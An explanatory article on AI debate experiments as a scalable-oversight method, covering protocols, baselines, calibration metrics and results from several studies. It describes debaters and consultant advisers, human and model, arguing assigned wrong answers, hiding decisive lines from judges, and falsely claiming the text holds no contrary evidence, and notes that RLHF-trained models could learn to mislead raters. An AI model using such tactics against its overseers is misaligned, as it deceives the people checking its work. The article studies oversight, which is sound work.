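# How accurate and how well calibrated are the judges in AI debate experiments?

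## How are these experiments set up, and what do they measure?

AI debate is a proposed way of supervising AI systems that know more than the people who check their work. Two systems argue for opposing answers to a question, and a judge who knows less than either of them reads the arguments and picks an answer. A common alternative, reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), trains a system on people's ratings of its answers, but it favours answers that merely look true when the raters can't tell them from true ones. Debate is a form of "scalable oversight", the name for methods meant to keep supervision accurate as the supervised systems improve. The debate experiments, most of them from 2023 to 2025, give a weaker judge, human or machine, the arguments of two stronger debaters and measure how often the judge picks the right answer. Several also ask how confident the judge is and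 compare that confidence with how often the judge is right.

*AI safety via debate* (Irving, Christiano and Amodei, 2018) described the original game. Two agents see a question and each states an answer. They take turns making short statements up to a limit, and a human then decides which of them gave the most true and useful information. One agent's win is the other's loss. The plan was to train a system by having it play this game against itself, much as the program AlphaZero learned Go. After training, nobody would need to run the debate, because an agent that expects an able opponent should open with an answer that would survive a debate. The proposal depends on the claim that "it is harder to lie than to refute a lie". Irving and colleagues did not prove this claim, and they called its truth in any particular setting an empirical matter.

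Their reason for optimism came from complexity theory, the study of how much computation a problem needs. They modeled the human judge as a fast algorithm $H$ that can check only simple statements. On its own, $H$ can settle only easy questions. If one agent supplies a piece of evidence $x$ for it to check, it can settle any question of the form $\exists x.\,H(q,x)$, the class known as NP. If two agents alternate, the form becomes $\exists x_0 \forall x_1 \exists x_2 \ldots H(q,x_0,x_1,\ldots)$, and with enough turns this covers PSPACE, the problems a computer can solve with a modest amount of memory, however long it takes. For example, Alice might claim to know how many primes there are up to some enormous number. She must also give the count for the lower half of the range. If her total is wrong, her count for at least one half is wrong too, and Bob points to that half. Alice splits it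 again, and so on until the two disagree about a single number. The judge only has to check whether that number is prime.

The argument assumes perfect play by debaters with unlimited computing power. Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras (2023), in *Scalable AI Safety via Doubly-Efficient Debate*, objected that the honest side might need an exponential number of steps to make its case, and they designed protocols in which a polynomial number is enough even when the dishonest side has exponentially many. We can infer little from either result about a person reading two pages of prose, whom a liar might confuse. Barnes, Christiano and colleagues, in *Writeup*, describe work at OpenAI in late 2019 on how evaluators could get correct answers out of experts without being experts. The later experiments measure how well evaluators can do this. Most of them leave out the training that the 2018 proposal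 was about. They take debaters as they are, assign each one a side, and evaluate the judge.

### One debate, from question to verdict

Most of the early experiments draw their questions from one dataset, *QuALITY* (Pang, Parrish and colleagues, 2021). It contains 6,737 multiple-choice questions about 381 English texts, which average about 5,000 tokens (a token is a word or part of one). The question writers read each text in full and wrote four options per question. Five annotators then tried every question with 40 seconds to search the text and 5 more to answer, while others had no time limit. The questions that most of the timed annotators got wrong make up the HARD subset, about half the total. New readers without a time limit, voting in groups of three, got 89.1% of the HARD questions right.

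In *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers*, Khan, Hughes and colleagues (2024) staged debates between language models on HARD questions and printed several transcripts. One question was who Teena is and what part she plays in the first two chapters of a science-fiction story. According to answer A, which is correct, she is Eddie's friend and neighbour, and the two go prospecting, find no radioactivity and have lunch. According to answer B, Eddie teaches her about isotopes on a hike in the hills behind the college.

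In the first round, neither debater sees the other's argument. Debater A quotes lines about searching most of the forenoon and about eating sandwiches and going home. Debater B quotes Eddie on how scientists make ordinary elements radioactive inside a uranium pile, and presents this as part of the hike. In the second round, Debater A answers that the explanation comes later, at dinner, and quotes Teena's mother asking Eddie what a radioisotope is. Debater B responds with more of Eddie's physics. In the third round, Debater A repeats the order of events, and Debater B argues instead that Teena is learning from Eddie throughout the story. The judge, a person who has not read the story, writes that the isotope conversation seems to have taken place at dinner and assigns 85% probability to Debater A's answer.

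The physics lesson does occur in the story, but Debater B misstates when. A judge who didn't have the text could hardly have caught the error without an opponent who had read it and could quote the line that settled the question.

Such a debate depends heavily on quotes, so the experimenters check them. Software compares each quote with the story, ignoring punctuation and capital letters, and marks exact matches as verified. Khan and colleagues told their judges to trust only verified quotes. The 2018 proposal had already required that the evidence debaters reveal be impossible to fake, since there is no point debating a coin toss if nobody ever shows the coin. But verification only confirms that the words appear in the story. In another of the transcripts, the debaters are asked what a man called Paul is doing in Tangier. Two characters state their business in neighbouring lines, and the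 debaters disagree about which of them is Paul. Both quotes are genuine, but neither contains the words "said Paul". The judge chose the wrong answer with 55% confidence.

Formats differ between laboratories. Khan and colleagues fixed the length at three rounds, with up to 150 words per argument and 900 per transcript. In some of their debates the judge could comment between rounds, and in others the judge only read. *Debate Helps Supervise Unreliable Experts* (Michael, Mahdi and colleagues, 2023) used human debaters in its main experiment, most of them from New York University's debate team. After simultaneous opening statements, the debaters spoke in turn, with 750 characters each, of which at most 250 could be quotation. The judge stated a probability after every round and decided when to stop.

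Every team adapts QuALITY. Both of these teams kept only the science-fiction stories, where general knowledge is little help, and only questions that every annotator working without a time limit had answered correctly. They cut the four answer options to two, the right one and the wrong one that annotators had most often named as the best distractor, so a random guess is right half the time. In *On scalable oversight with weak LLMs judging strong LLMs*, Kenton, Siegel and colleagues (2024) generally paired the right answer with a random wrong one. That probably makes the judge's choice easier, which is one reason not to compare accuracy figures from different teams as if they came from the same test.

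The dataset may also suit this kind of debate unusually well. *L-Eval* (2023), a benchmark for models that read long inputs, reports that some QuALITY questions had annotation errors and had to be corrected or deleted, and that a few extracted paragraphs are enough to answer most of the rest. When the answer sits in a paragraph or two, a debater can show the judge most of the relevant text. Michael's and Khan's teams excluded the extreme case by using only questions that need more than a sentence or so of context, though their criteria differed slightly. In the HARD subset, Pang and colleagues' annotators rated a third or more of the text as necessary only 26% of the time.

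### Consultancy and the baselines

An accuracy figure for debate means little without a baseline. Michael and colleagues introduced one called consultancy, in which a single adviser argues for one of the two answers and the judge may question the adviser before deciding. The adviser's answer is right half the time, but the judge does not know when. The adviser gets twice as much space as each debater, to keep the total amount of argument equal.

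Michael and colleagues meant consultancy as a worst case of RLHF. In both, one person hears from a single expert who may be unreliable. Consultancy deliberately introduces deception, which ordinary RLHF could produce without instructing the model to deceive. A model trained with ordinary RLHF may be right far more than half the time, but it could learn to mislead its raters wherever they fail to notice.

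The weakness of relying on a single adviser is that the adviser can leave out evidence. One of Khan and colleagues' transcripts concerns Haron Gorka, a stranger nobody in town has heard of. He is a visitor from another star system, and in one line of the story another character, complaining about him, mentions centuries of trips to other stars from a home near Canopus. The adviser, defending the claim that he is merely staying in town under a false name, never quotes that line, which an opponent could have used to rebut the claim. When the judge suggests that he might be an interstellar visitor, the adviser replies that nothing in the story shows the townspeople are aware of one, and the judge gives in.

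Because the adviser's side is fixed in advance, accuracy in consultancy is the average of two quite different numbers:

$$\text{accuracy} = \tfrac{1}{2}\left(\text{accuracy with a right adviser} + \text{accuracy with a wrong adviser}\right)$$

A judge who believes every adviser gets 100% on the first and 0% on the second, and so ends at 50%. This is why Kenton and colleagues suspect that consultancy is an easy opponent for debate to beat. A win over it shows that an adversary helps a judge who would otherwise depend on an adviser as likely to be wrong as right. It leaves open whether the judge would have done just as well with no advice at all. (In open consultancy and open debate, variants meant to be closer to actual use, the adviser or one of the debaters argues for the answer it would itself choose.)

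In the unaided baseline, the judge sees only the question and the two answers. If the judge has never read the story, accuracy should be near 50%. If it is well above that, the wording of the options may give the answer away, or the judge may know the text. This is a particular concern with model judges, because the stories are in the public domain and Michael and colleagues think GPT-4 was probably trained on them. The human judges in their study mostly started out not knowing the answer, and in 91% of the debates their opening probability was between 45% and 55%.

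In the full-text baseline, the judge reads the whole source and answers directly. This gives a rough ceiling on judge accuracy. Khan and colleagues did not run this baseline with human judges. They relied instead on the 89% accuracy that Pang and colleagues had reported, which they took as a lower bound because their own questions had passed a stricter filter. Michael and colleagues asked their debaters after each debate whether the official answer was correct, and estimated a ceiling of about 92.5% from the doubtful cases. Even a perfect judge of perfect debates might score below 100%, because some of the official answers are arguable.

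With a floor and a ceiling one can ask how much of the distance a protocol covers. Khan and colleagues call this the performance gap recovered:

$$\text{PGR} = \frac{\text{protocol accuracy} - \text{unaided accuracy}}{\text{full-text accuracy} - \text{unaided accuracy}}$$

If judges score 50% unaided, 90% with the full text and 80% after a debate, the debate has closed three quarters of the gap between the first two scores. Kenton and colleagues count debate as a clear success only if judges score far above the unaided baseline and, where there is a text to read, as well as judges who read it.

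### Two ways of making a judge weaker

Debate is meant for a future in which the debaters are more capable than any human judge. Experimenters have to imitate that gap with the judges and models they have now, in one of two ways.

In the hidden-text setting, the debaters can read the source text and the judge cannot. The judge may be as capable as the debaters, or even the same model, but can learn about the text only through them. Khan and colleagues recommend this setup because the judge cannot ignore the debate and rely on prior knowledge, and because experimenters can use the best available model as judge. They also found that models argue for wrong answers more willingly in this setting, because a long story usually contains some lines that can be used to support either side. On questions with a clear right answer, models trained to be honest often conceded.

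In the shared-information setting, the judge sees the same material as the debaters but is less capable. This setting comes from an experimental design called sandwiching, which Kenton and colleagues trace to work from 2021 and 2022. In sandwiching, a model's ability lies between that of a weaker group and a stronger one, and the experiment tests whether the weaker group can use the model to match the stronger one. Kenton and colleagues used weaker language models as the weaker group and the dataset's labels in place of the stronger one. Their shared-information tasks include school mathematics, formal logic, graduate-level science and questions about images. In the main experiments, Gemini 1.5 Pro, a Google model from 2024, argued both sides, and the judges ranged from Gemma 7B, a small open model, to Gemini 1.5 Pro itself.

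The unaided baseline is harder to beat when the judge and debaters share the same information than when the text is hidden from the judge. With the text hidden, the unaided judge is close to guessing, and almost any accurate quotation ought to help. Debate should beat that baseline easily, so the important result is the size of the margin. With shared information, the unaided judge already has everything needed to answer and often answers well, and a persuasive argument for the wrong side can make its answers worse. This setting has no full-text baseline because no text is withheld.

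Kenton and colleagues regard hiding the text as an artificial handicap, and argue that superhuman systems will differ from people in reasoning and factual knowledge as well as in what they have read. That seems right in the long run. The hidden-text results still have some value, because an overseer who has no time to read what a system has read is in much the same position as a judge without the story. But success with a judge who lacks the text is weak evidence of success with a judge who is less capable, and vice versa. Some experiments combine the two handicaps, as when a small model judges a debate about an article it cannot see, and either could cause a poor score.

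### Accuracy, confidence and calibration

Judge accuracy is the share of questions on which the judge picks the correct answer. It treats a hesitant verdict and a certain one alike. To tell them apart, the experimenters also collect a probability. Khan and colleagues had human judges state a confidence between 5% and 95%. For model judges they read it off the model's output, by taking the probabilities the model gives to "A" and to "B" as its next word and rescaling them to add up to one. (Researchers also measure persuasiveness, how often a debater wins the verdict whichever answer it defends, but that is a property of debaters.)

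Let $c_i$ be the confidence a judge places in the chosen answer on question $i$, and let $o_i$ be 1 if that answer is correct and 0 if it is not. With two options, $c_i$ runs from 50% to 100%. A judge is calibrated if, at each confidence level $c$, a share $c$ of the verdicts are correct. The judge is overconfident if the share is lower than $c$ and underconfident if it is higher. The same judge can be underconfident at 60% and overconfident at 95%. If the scale stops at 95%, a judge who is right 99% of the time at that setting will look underconfident without being so.

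A common summary is the expected calibration error. Sort the verdicts into bins by confidence (Michael and colleagues use bins ten percentage points wide), compare the average confidence in each bin with the share correct, and average the gaps:

$$\text{ECE} = \sum_k \frac{n_k}{N}\,\bigl|\,a_k - c_k\,\bigr|$$

Here $n_k$ is the number of verdicts in bin $k$, $N$ is the total number of verdicts, $a_k$ is the share of verdicts in the bin that are correct, and $c_k$ is their average confidence. A score of zero means perfect calibration.

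The Brier score skips the bins. It is the mean squared distance between the stated probability and what happened, and lower is better:

$$\text{Brier} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_i (c_i - o_i)^2$$

The judge in the Teena debate said 85% and was right, which contributes $0.15^2 = 0.0225$. The judge in the Tangier debate said 55% and was wrong, which contributes $0.55^2 = 0.3025$. The same mistake at 95% would have contributed about 0.90. A judge who always says 50% scores 0.25, regardless of which answers are correct.

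The logarithmic score looks only at the probability $p_i^*$ that the judge gave to the correct answer:

$$\text{Log score} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_i \log_2 p_i^*$$

The score is never above zero, and closer to zero is better. A judge who always answers 50% scores $-1$. Michael and colleagues ranked their judges by this score minus 0.05 for each extra round the judge asked for, so that a judge would stop when they expected another round to raise their score by less than 0.05.

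Both scores are what statisticians call strictly proper, which means that a judge does best on average by reporting an honest belief. For the Brier score the proof takes one line. Suppose a judge really believes an answer is correct with probability $q$ but reports $c$. The expected penalty is

$$q(1-c)^2 + (1-q)c^2 = (c-q)^2 + q(1-q)$$

and only the first term depends on the report. It vanishes at $c = q$, so shading the report in either direction can only hurt. For the logarithmic score, setting the derivative of $q\log c + (1-q)\log(1-c)$ to zero gives $c = q$ again. The two part company over extreme errors. A squared error cannot exceed 1, whereas a judge who says 100% and is wrong receives a logarithmic score of minus infinity, from which no later record can recover.

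Selective accuracy and coverage treat confidence as a filter. Choose a threshold and throw out every verdict below it. Coverage is the share of verdicts that remain, and selective accuracy is the share of the remaining ones that are correct:

$$\text{coverage}(\tau) = \frac{\#\{i : c_i \ge \tau\}}{N}, \qquad \text{selective accuracy}(\tau) = \frac{\#\{i : c_i \ge \tau \text{ and } o_i = 1\}}{\#\{i : c_i \ge \tau\}}$$

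The curve of accuracy against coverage comes closest to how a supervisor might use a judge, acting on the confident verdicts and sending the doubtful ones elsewhere. It depends only on how the judge's confidence ranks the verdicts. A judge who overstates every confidence therefore gets the same curve as a calibrated judge who ranks the verdicts in the same order.

### Why a lower Brier score need not mean better calibration

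Suppose judge A gives ten verdicts, all at 90% confidence, and eight are right. A is overconfident by ten points, and its Brier score is $(8 \times 0.1^2 + 2 \times 0.9^2)/10 = 0.17$. If A had said 80% each time, it would have been perfectly calibrated and scored 0.16. Judge B also gets eight of ten right, but gives five verdicts at 100%, all right, and five at 60%, three of them right. B is also perfectly calibrated, and scores 0.12. Judge C has the same record as B but says 70% where B says 60%, so C is overconfident on those five verdicts.

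| Judge | Verdicts right | ECE | Brier score | Log score |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| A, saying 90% | 8 of 10 | 0.10 | 0.17 | −0.79 |
| A, saying 80% | 8 of 10 | 0 | 0.16 | −0.72 |
| B, saying 100% and 60% | 8 of 10 | 0 | 0.12 | −0.49 |
| C, saying 100% and 70% | 8 of 10 | 0.05 | 0.125 | −0.50 |

All four rows have the same accuracy. A at 80% and B are equally well calibrated, but only B's confidence shows which verdicts to trust. Keeping only the verdicts with confidence above 75% leaves half of B's, all of them correct. The same threshold keeps all ten of A's verdicts, including the two wrong ones, and no other threshold can separate them because A's confidence is the same for every verdict.

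The identity in the proof above explains the gap. Group the verdicts by stated confidence and put the observed share correct, $a_k$, in the place of the belief $q$. The Brier score then splits in two:

$$\text{Brier} = \sum_k \frac{n_k}{N}(c_k - a_k)^2 \;+\; \sum_k \frac{n_k}{N}\,a_k(1-a_k)$$

The first sum measures miscalibration. The second is small when the verdicts within each group are nearly all right or nearly all wrong, and it doesn't depend on whether the stated probabilities match how often the judge is right. The two parts are 0.01 and 0.16 for A at 90%, 0 and 0.12 for B, and 0.005 and 0.12 for C. Although C is miscalibrated, its total of 0.125 is better than the 0.16 that A gets when perfectly calibrated.

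Ten verdicts would not be enough to show that A is miscalibrated. A judge who is right 90% of the time will get eight or fewer right in about a quarter of such sets of ten. Measuring calibration takes many verdicts at each level of confidence, so Michael and colleagues drew their calibration curves from the probabilities judges gave at every turn of a debate, not only the last.

Khan and colleagues take a lower Brier score as a sign of better calibration when they compare debate with consultancy. This inference is unsafe because a difference in accuracy can change the score by itself, and their judges were also right more often in debate. For example, someone who says 90% on every question and is right 90% of the time scores 0.09, while someone who says 75% and is right 75% of the time scores 0.19, even though both are equally well calibrated.

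## Does debate help judges who cannot see the text?

In each of two experiments, from 2023 and 2024, human judges who had no access to the story were right about ten percentage points more often after a debate than after a consultancy. In two earlier experiments, from 2022, judges could skim the story, and the arguments did not help them. Explaining this difference would help show whether judges gain from the arguing or only from the pieces of text that debaters show them.

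### The null results of 2022

Parrish, Trivedi and colleagues (2022), in *Single-Turn Debate Does Not Help Humans Answer Hard Reading-Comprehension Questions*, hired 14 experienced writers to read QuALITY stories. Each writer argued for an assigned answer, right or wrong, in at most 500 characters, and picked one to three short passages from the story as evidence. The two writers worked independently, so neither replied to the other. Writers earned a bonus whenever a judge chose their answer, and five times as much if the answer was wrong. The judges were 194 workers on Amazon's Mechanical Turk, who had 90 seconds to choose between the two answers. They could see the whole story and click on a quoted passage to find it in the text.

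Some judges saw only the story, some also saw the quoted passages for both answers, and some saw the passages and the arguments. Judges were more accurate with the passages, but adding the arguments did not help. Parrish and colleagues reported accuracy for three groups of questions, based on how they had chosen the wrong option. In the largest group, about half of the questions, judges got 68.0% right with the story alone, 73.3% with the passages, and 71.7% with the passages and arguments. The three conditions ranked in the same order in the two smaller groups.

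The arguments did affect the judges. Every ten extra words raised an answer's share of the votes by about 1.2 points, and every extra passage raised it by 4.2, but the extra votes were no more likely to go to the right answer. In a follow-up survey of 91 judges, 51 reported using the arguments, while 21 said they had ignored them from the start or stopped using them because they seemed misleading. The two groups were about equally accurate, but judges who reported reading the passages did better than those who skipped them.

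Parrish and colleagues thought that adding rebuttals might help, and they tested this in a second experiment, reported in *Two-Turn Debate Doesn't Help Humans Answer Hard Reading Comprehension Questions* (Parrish, Trivedi and colleagues, 2022). New writers rebutted each of the original arguments. The team started with 32 judges and kept the 16 who did best in a pilot. The judges gave one verdict after the opening arguments and another after the counter-arguments, with the story open and up to five minutes for each verdict. They could also abstain.

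Judges given the story and the quoted passages but no arguments were right 74.8% of the time and wrong 17.1% of the time, and abstained on the rest. With the opening arguments, they were right 72.8% of the time and wrong 20.4%. Adding the counter-arguments barely changed these figures, to 72.2% and 20.7%. None of the differences was statistically significant. The team then changed the payments so that judges did best to abstain unless they were at least 75% sure. Wrong verdicts fell to between 13% and 14%, with or without arguments.

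Poor writing doesn't explain the result. Team members rated a sample of the arguments from 1 to 10, according to whether they could think of a better one, and every type averaged above 7. They also found that 85% to 90% of the counter-arguments clearly answered the argument they were meant to attack. A more likely explanation is that some questions asked for interpretation, for example of a story's mood, and a writer could make a fair case for either answer.

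Michael and colleagues pointed to three features of these experiments that might have hidden a benefit. The judges could skim the story, so they needed the arguments less. The writers knew the exchange would end after at most one reply, so a lie in the last statement would go unanswered. The judges also couldn't ask questions. The later designs changed all three.

| Experiment | Who argued | What judges saw of the story | Length | Questions from the judge |
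| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Parrish and colleagues, one turn | Hired writers | All of it, for 90 seconds | One argument per side | No |
| Parrish and colleagues, two turns | Hired writers | All of it, for up to 5 minutes per verdict | One argument and one counter-argument per side | No |
| Michael and colleagues | Students and researchers, or GPT-4 | Only what debaters quoted | Until the judge stopped | Yes |
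| Khan and colleagues | Language models | Only what debaters quoted | Three rounds | In some debates |

### Human debaters

Michael and colleagues collected 413 sessions between February and August 2023. Their 19 participants were 12 undergraduates from the university's debate team, six members of the research team and a master's student who had studied Jewish legal argument for six years. Participants served as both debaters and judges, but nobody judged two questions about the same story.

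Judges were right in 84% of 154 debates between people and in 74% of 96 consultancies with a human adviser. Debate closed about 80% of the gap between an unaided baseline of about 50% and the ceiling of 92.5%, and consultancy closed about 56%.

The ten-point difference between the protocols is less certain than the improvement over guessing. If the two protocols were equally good, chance would produce a gap this large about 4% of the time. A rough 95% interval for the difference runs from about zero to 21 points, and even that assumes the sessions were independent, although many shared a story or a judge. The team also didn't randomly assign sessions to protocols. It had been collecting debates since February and introduced consultancy only in June, so judges had months of practice with debates before their first consultancy. Michael and colleagues reran the comparison with a statistical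 model that allows for differences in skill between judges, and the result stayed just below the usual 0.05 threshold for significance (p = 0.0487), but that model can't correct for practice.

Debates were also shorter than consultancies, averaging 2.7 rounds against 4.0 and containing about two thirds as much text. Judges made more mistakes in consultancies, even though human advisers showed them more of the story (5.8% on average) than human debaters did (3.5%).

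Most of the judges' mistakes came from advisers who defended the wrong answer, who fooled the judge 40% of the time. The team held regular meetings where participants compared tactics. Judges learned to ask for quotes from parts of the story that the adviser hadn't mentioned, and to present the case for the other answer and ask the adviser for evidence against it. Advisers learned that when a judge asked for evidence for the other answer, they could reply that the story contained none, which a judge without the story could not check.

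When GPT-4 replaced the human debaters, debate no longer showed an advantage over consultancy. Judges were right in 78% of 87 debates and 80% of 76 consultancies, though these samples are too small to rule out even a ten-point advantage for debate. The advantage may have vanished because GPT-4 lied poorly. In consultancies, judges were right 87% of the time when it argued for the wrong answer and only 74% of the time when it argued for the right one. Michael and colleagues suggest that judges who caught GPT-4 in a clumsy lie knew it was arguing for the wrong answer, while judges who caught no lie remained in doubt.

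GPT-4 was also a poor debater. In each round, it and its opponent together quoted about a third as much new text as two human debaters did, and 35% of what they quoted repeated earlier quotes, compared with 3% for humans. Judges rated GPT-4 poorly on how well it answered its opponent's points. If neither debater quotes the line that settles the question, the debate gives the judge little that a single adviser couldn't provide.

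### Language models as debaters

Khan and colleagues got much better results from language models. Their main debaters were copies of GPT-4-Turbo, a 2023 OpenAI model, strengthened by a method called best-of-N. For each turn, the model wrote 16 candidate arguments. Another copy, playing the judge without access to the story, scored them for persuasiveness, and the debater used the highest-scoring one. The adviser in consultancy also used best-of-N.

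The team recruited 30 human judges with strong reasoning skills and paid them $35 an hour. The judges spent a week practising on easier questions, with the correct answers shown afterwards, and then a week on hard questions without the answers. The team dropped nine of them for disagreeing too often with the other judges or for writing weak explanations. It ignored accuracy when deciding whom to drop, because people who supervise a system that knows more than they do won't have an answer key. It later found that ranking the judges by agreement gave much the same order as ranking them by accuracy. The results therefore describe trained and selected judges, and we should expect untrained, unselected people to do worse.

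The 21 remaining judges gave 953 verdicts on a test set of 47 questions, each from a different story. Each judge saw a given question under only one protocol. GPT-4-Turbo judged the same questions.

| Judge | Unaided | Consultancy | Debate | With the full text |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| People | 60% | 78% | 88% | At least 89% (not measured in this study) |
| Language model | 48% | 54% | 76% | 92.5% |

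Debate closed 97% of the gap for human judges if people with the full text would have scored 89%, or 70% if they would have scored 100%. For the model judge, debate closed 63% of the gap, while consultancy closed only 13%.

The 60% figure for unaided people comes from a separate batch of 24 questions that the team ran after the main test, so the 28-point gain from debate compares results on different questions. The figure is also well above 50%, perhaps because the wording of some answers revealed whether they were correct. The comparison between debate and consultancy is more reliable, because both used the same 47 questions. The advantage of debate was clearly significant when judges only read the transcript (p = 0.001) and narrowly significant when they could take part (p = 0.048).

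The 953 verdicts cover only 47 questions, so they carry less information than verdicts on 953 separate questions would. The preliminary experiments partly make up for this. Over five weeks, the team ran seven smaller experiments, mostly on 16 or 32 questions each, with different prompts, models and argument lengths. Debate beat consultancy every time the team compared them. Accuracy in debates that judges only read stayed between 86% and 92% throughout these experiments and the main test. Debate still beat consultancy when one experiment gave advisers twice as many words as each debater, to test whether debates had been winning only because their transcripts were longer.

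The first of these small experiments used GPT-4 with the same 32,000-token window as in Michael and colleagues' study, and no best-of-N. Debate did better there too, so the choice of model can't be the whole reason the earlier study found no difference. The prompts and judges also differed, and the earlier study had fewer than 90 sessions per protocol, so its result might be partly due to chance.

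Combining verdicts raised accuracy further. Several judges had answered each question under each protocol, each reading a freshly generated transcript. Khan and colleagues added up the confidence these judges placed in each answer and chose the answer with the higher total, which raised accuracy in debate from 88% to between 95% and 98%. It isn't clear whether this cancels out the judges' mistakes or the debaters', because both the judge and the transcript changed from one verdict to the next.

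### Stronger and weaker model judges

People scored higher than the model judge under every protocol. The gap was by far the largest in consultancy, where the model scored 54%, only six points above its unaided baseline and close to what a judge who believes every adviser would get. Khan and colleagues noticed while writing their prompts that models tended to believe whatever they were told unless the instructions warned them against it.

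The team then tested judge models of different strengths on a larger set of 400 questions, giving each the same transcripts. The models tended to favour whichever answer came first, so the team had each one judge every debate twice, with the sides swapped. Stronger models were more accurate in debate, but hardly more so in consultancy. They gained more from reading the full text, so consultancy closed a smaller share of the gap as the judge improved.

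Other ways of improving the judge had similarly uneven effects. Taking the majority of several verdicts from GPT-4-Turbo on the same transcript added about four points in debate and subtracted up to half a point in consultancy. Showing GPT-4-Turbo a few earlier debates with the correct answers added about six points in debate. The team also trained GPT-3.5-Turbo, a weaker model, on 569 examples from the human debates Michael and colleagues had collected. Training it to give the correct answer brought it level with Claude 2.1, a stronger model from Anthropic, but training it to imitate the human judges' written reasoning made it worse.

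So part of the gap between 76% and the full-text score was due to the judge, and a judge that made better use of the same transcripts could close some of it. In consultancy, a better judge has less evidence to use, since the adviser may have left the decisive line out of the transcript.

### Questions from the judge, and extra rounds

Khan and colleagues found that letting the judge ask questions did not improve accuracy. They compared static debates, which the judge only read, with interactive ones, in which the judge could comment or ask questions between rounds. Human judges were equally accurate in both, and model judges did slightly worse when a model questioned the debaters.

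Adding rounds did not help much either. When GPT-4-Turbo argued for up to six rounds, model judges were most accurate after one or two. GPT-3.5-Turbo became clearly less accurate after the second round, while GPT-4-Turbo stayed about level. Khan and colleagues still used three rounds so that debaters could attack in the second and defend themselves in the third. *Training Language Models to Win Debates with Self-Play Improves Judge Accuracy* (2024) similarly reports that judges were equally accurate whether debaters trained to win had trained and argued for one turn or for two.

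In consultancy, by contrast, model judges became more accurate with more rounds, and advisers for the wrong answer became less persuasive. Khan and colleagues suspect that repeated questioning made the judge less willing to go along with the adviser. In debate, the opponent already raises objections, which may be why the judge's questions add nothing.

For human judges, the evidence on rounds is weaker because neither team assigned people at random to short and long debates. In Michael and colleagues' study, the judge chose when to stop, and a quarter of the debates that ended in a wrong verdict had lasted only one round. In another 8% of these debates, the judge changed sides and stopped at once, before either debater could respond. The team recommends making judges wait for one more round in both cases. The advice is sensible, but nobody knows how many of those judges would have changed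 their minds. Of the 16 judges who answered a survey for Khan and colleagues, 44% wanted more than three rounds and none usually decided after the first.

These results help explain what went wrong in 2022. Of the three features that Michael and colleagues blamed, the lack of questions seems to matter little, and so does the small number of rounds, at least for model judges. That leaves the judges' access to the story as the most likely cause. Judges who could skim the text were already right about two thirds of the time, and the quoted passages raised their accuracy a little. No experiment has changed only the judges' access, so this explanation is an inference from separate studies.

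The finding about rounds is also hard to reconcile with Irving and colleagues' case for debate, which depends on refutation. In a single round of simultaneous statements, the debaters can't refute each other because neither has seen what the other will say. If such a debate works as well as a longer one, the second debater must be contributing something other than refutation.

### Why judges go wrong

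Both teams reviewed the sessions that ended in a wrong verdict and labelled the causes. Michael and colleagues had about two dozen of these debates and about two dozen consultancies, all between people. Khan and colleagues had 161 wrong verdicts, from 12% of debates and 22% of consultancies. A session could receive more than one label, so the columns below don't add up to 100%.

| Cause of the wrong verdict | Debate, Michael and colleagues | Debate, Khan and colleagues | Consultancy, Michael and colleagues | Consultancy, Khan and colleagues |
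| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| The side with the right answer used its evidence badly | 46% | 67% | 20% | 13% |
| The judge could not get key evidence out of a wrong adviser | – | – | 52% | 74% |
| The judge missed a clear argument or piece of evidence | 38% | 25% | 20% | 11% |
| The debater with the right answer did not respond to the opponent | 21% | 26% | – | – |
| A mistaken intuition misled the judge | 29% | 5% | 24% | 3% |

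When debates went wrong, the most common cause was a mistake by the debater who had the right answer. Khan and colleagues often found that this debater had not used a line in the story that proved the answer or disproved the opponent's claim. Debaters also wasted space by repeating quotes from earlier rounds. In 26% of the debates that went wrong, the right answer was hard to prove with quotes, and in 14% it required a large inference or a guess beyond the text.

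In consultancy, the most common fault was that the adviser left out evidence against its answer, such as the line in the Haron Gorka transcript that would have shown its answer was wrong. Judges asked for opposing evidence but often got none. They then couldn't tell whether the adviser was honest and had none to give, or was dishonest and hiding it.

Both teams are optimistic about debate because of these patterns. Better debaters should miss fewer decisive quotes, whereas better advisers should hide them more skilfully. But a more skilful debater is also more likely to mislead the judge when defending the wrong answer, so the forecast needs the direct tests of debater skill that later experiments provide. The labels are only suggestive, because the people who assigned them knew the right answer and looked only at sessions that had failed. Debaters with the right answer may miss the best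 quote just as often in the debates they win. Checking this would require labelling a sample of successful debates in the same way.

### How much of the benefit is retrieval?

A sceptic could say that these experiments measure the benefit of seeing quotes from the text, rather than the benefit of debate. On this view, the judge can answer the question once the debaters have quoted the right passages, and their arguments add nothing. This concern is stronger for QuALITY, because a few paragraphs are often enough to answer one of its questions.

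In an experiment that bears directly on this objection, Khan and colleagues compared three versions of debate and consultancy, with GPT-4-Turbo both arguing and judging. In one version, the debaters or advisers could only quote the story. In another, they could only argue in their own words. The standard version allowed both quotes and arguments.

The judge was least accurate in both protocols when it saw arguments without quotes, because the side with the wrong answer could lie more easily. It was most accurate with quotes alone, well above the standard version, which included both. Khan and colleagues concluded that the arguments mainly helped the side with the wrong answer. They kept arguments in the main experiments because people find such transcripts more natural to read and because this format is closer to how people use language models.

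Evidence from human judges suggests the same. In the 2022 one-turn experiment, quoted passages raised accuracy by about five percentage points, and adding arguments did not raise it further. In Khan and colleagues' survey, 81% of the judges said they relied mostly on quotes.

Model judges can rely on a quote's verification mark as well as its words, and a judge that does so is only as reliable as the software that checks the quotes. Khan and colleagues took finished debates on 150 questions and marked one side's genuine quotes as unverified. Under their first instructions, the model judge believed unverified quotes as readily as verified ones. After they rewrote the instructions to stress verification, the judge became very accurate when the wrong side's quotes lost their marks, and inaccurate when the right side's did.

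The objection therefore seems right about where the useful information comes from, but the second debater may still help. In Michael and colleagues' study, advisers in consultancy quoted more per round than a pair of debaters did and showed the judge more of the story overall, yet their judges were less accurate. In Khan and colleagues' study, advisers had the same quotation tool and the same total number of words as the debaters. Since consultancy left at least as much room for quotes, the most likely reason its judges made more mistakes is that nobody was looking for quotes on the other side. Two debaters with opposite goals search the story for different things, so together they are more likely to find the line that settles the question. This would also explain why one round can be enough.

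Michael and colleagues offer a different explanation, which gives more weight to the arguing. In their account, a claim becomes more credible when an able opponent could have refuted it but didn't, so debaters need to quote less than advisers do. The quotes-only results are evidence against this when GPT-4-Turbo is the judge. People may be better at drawing conclusions from an opponent's failure to refute a claim, but neither team tested human judges with quotes alone.

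The two teams also didn't run the experiment that would settle the matter, a comparison between debate and a neutral search tool that finds relevant passages without defending either answer. If judges did as well with such a tool, debate would be unnecessary for questions about short stories.

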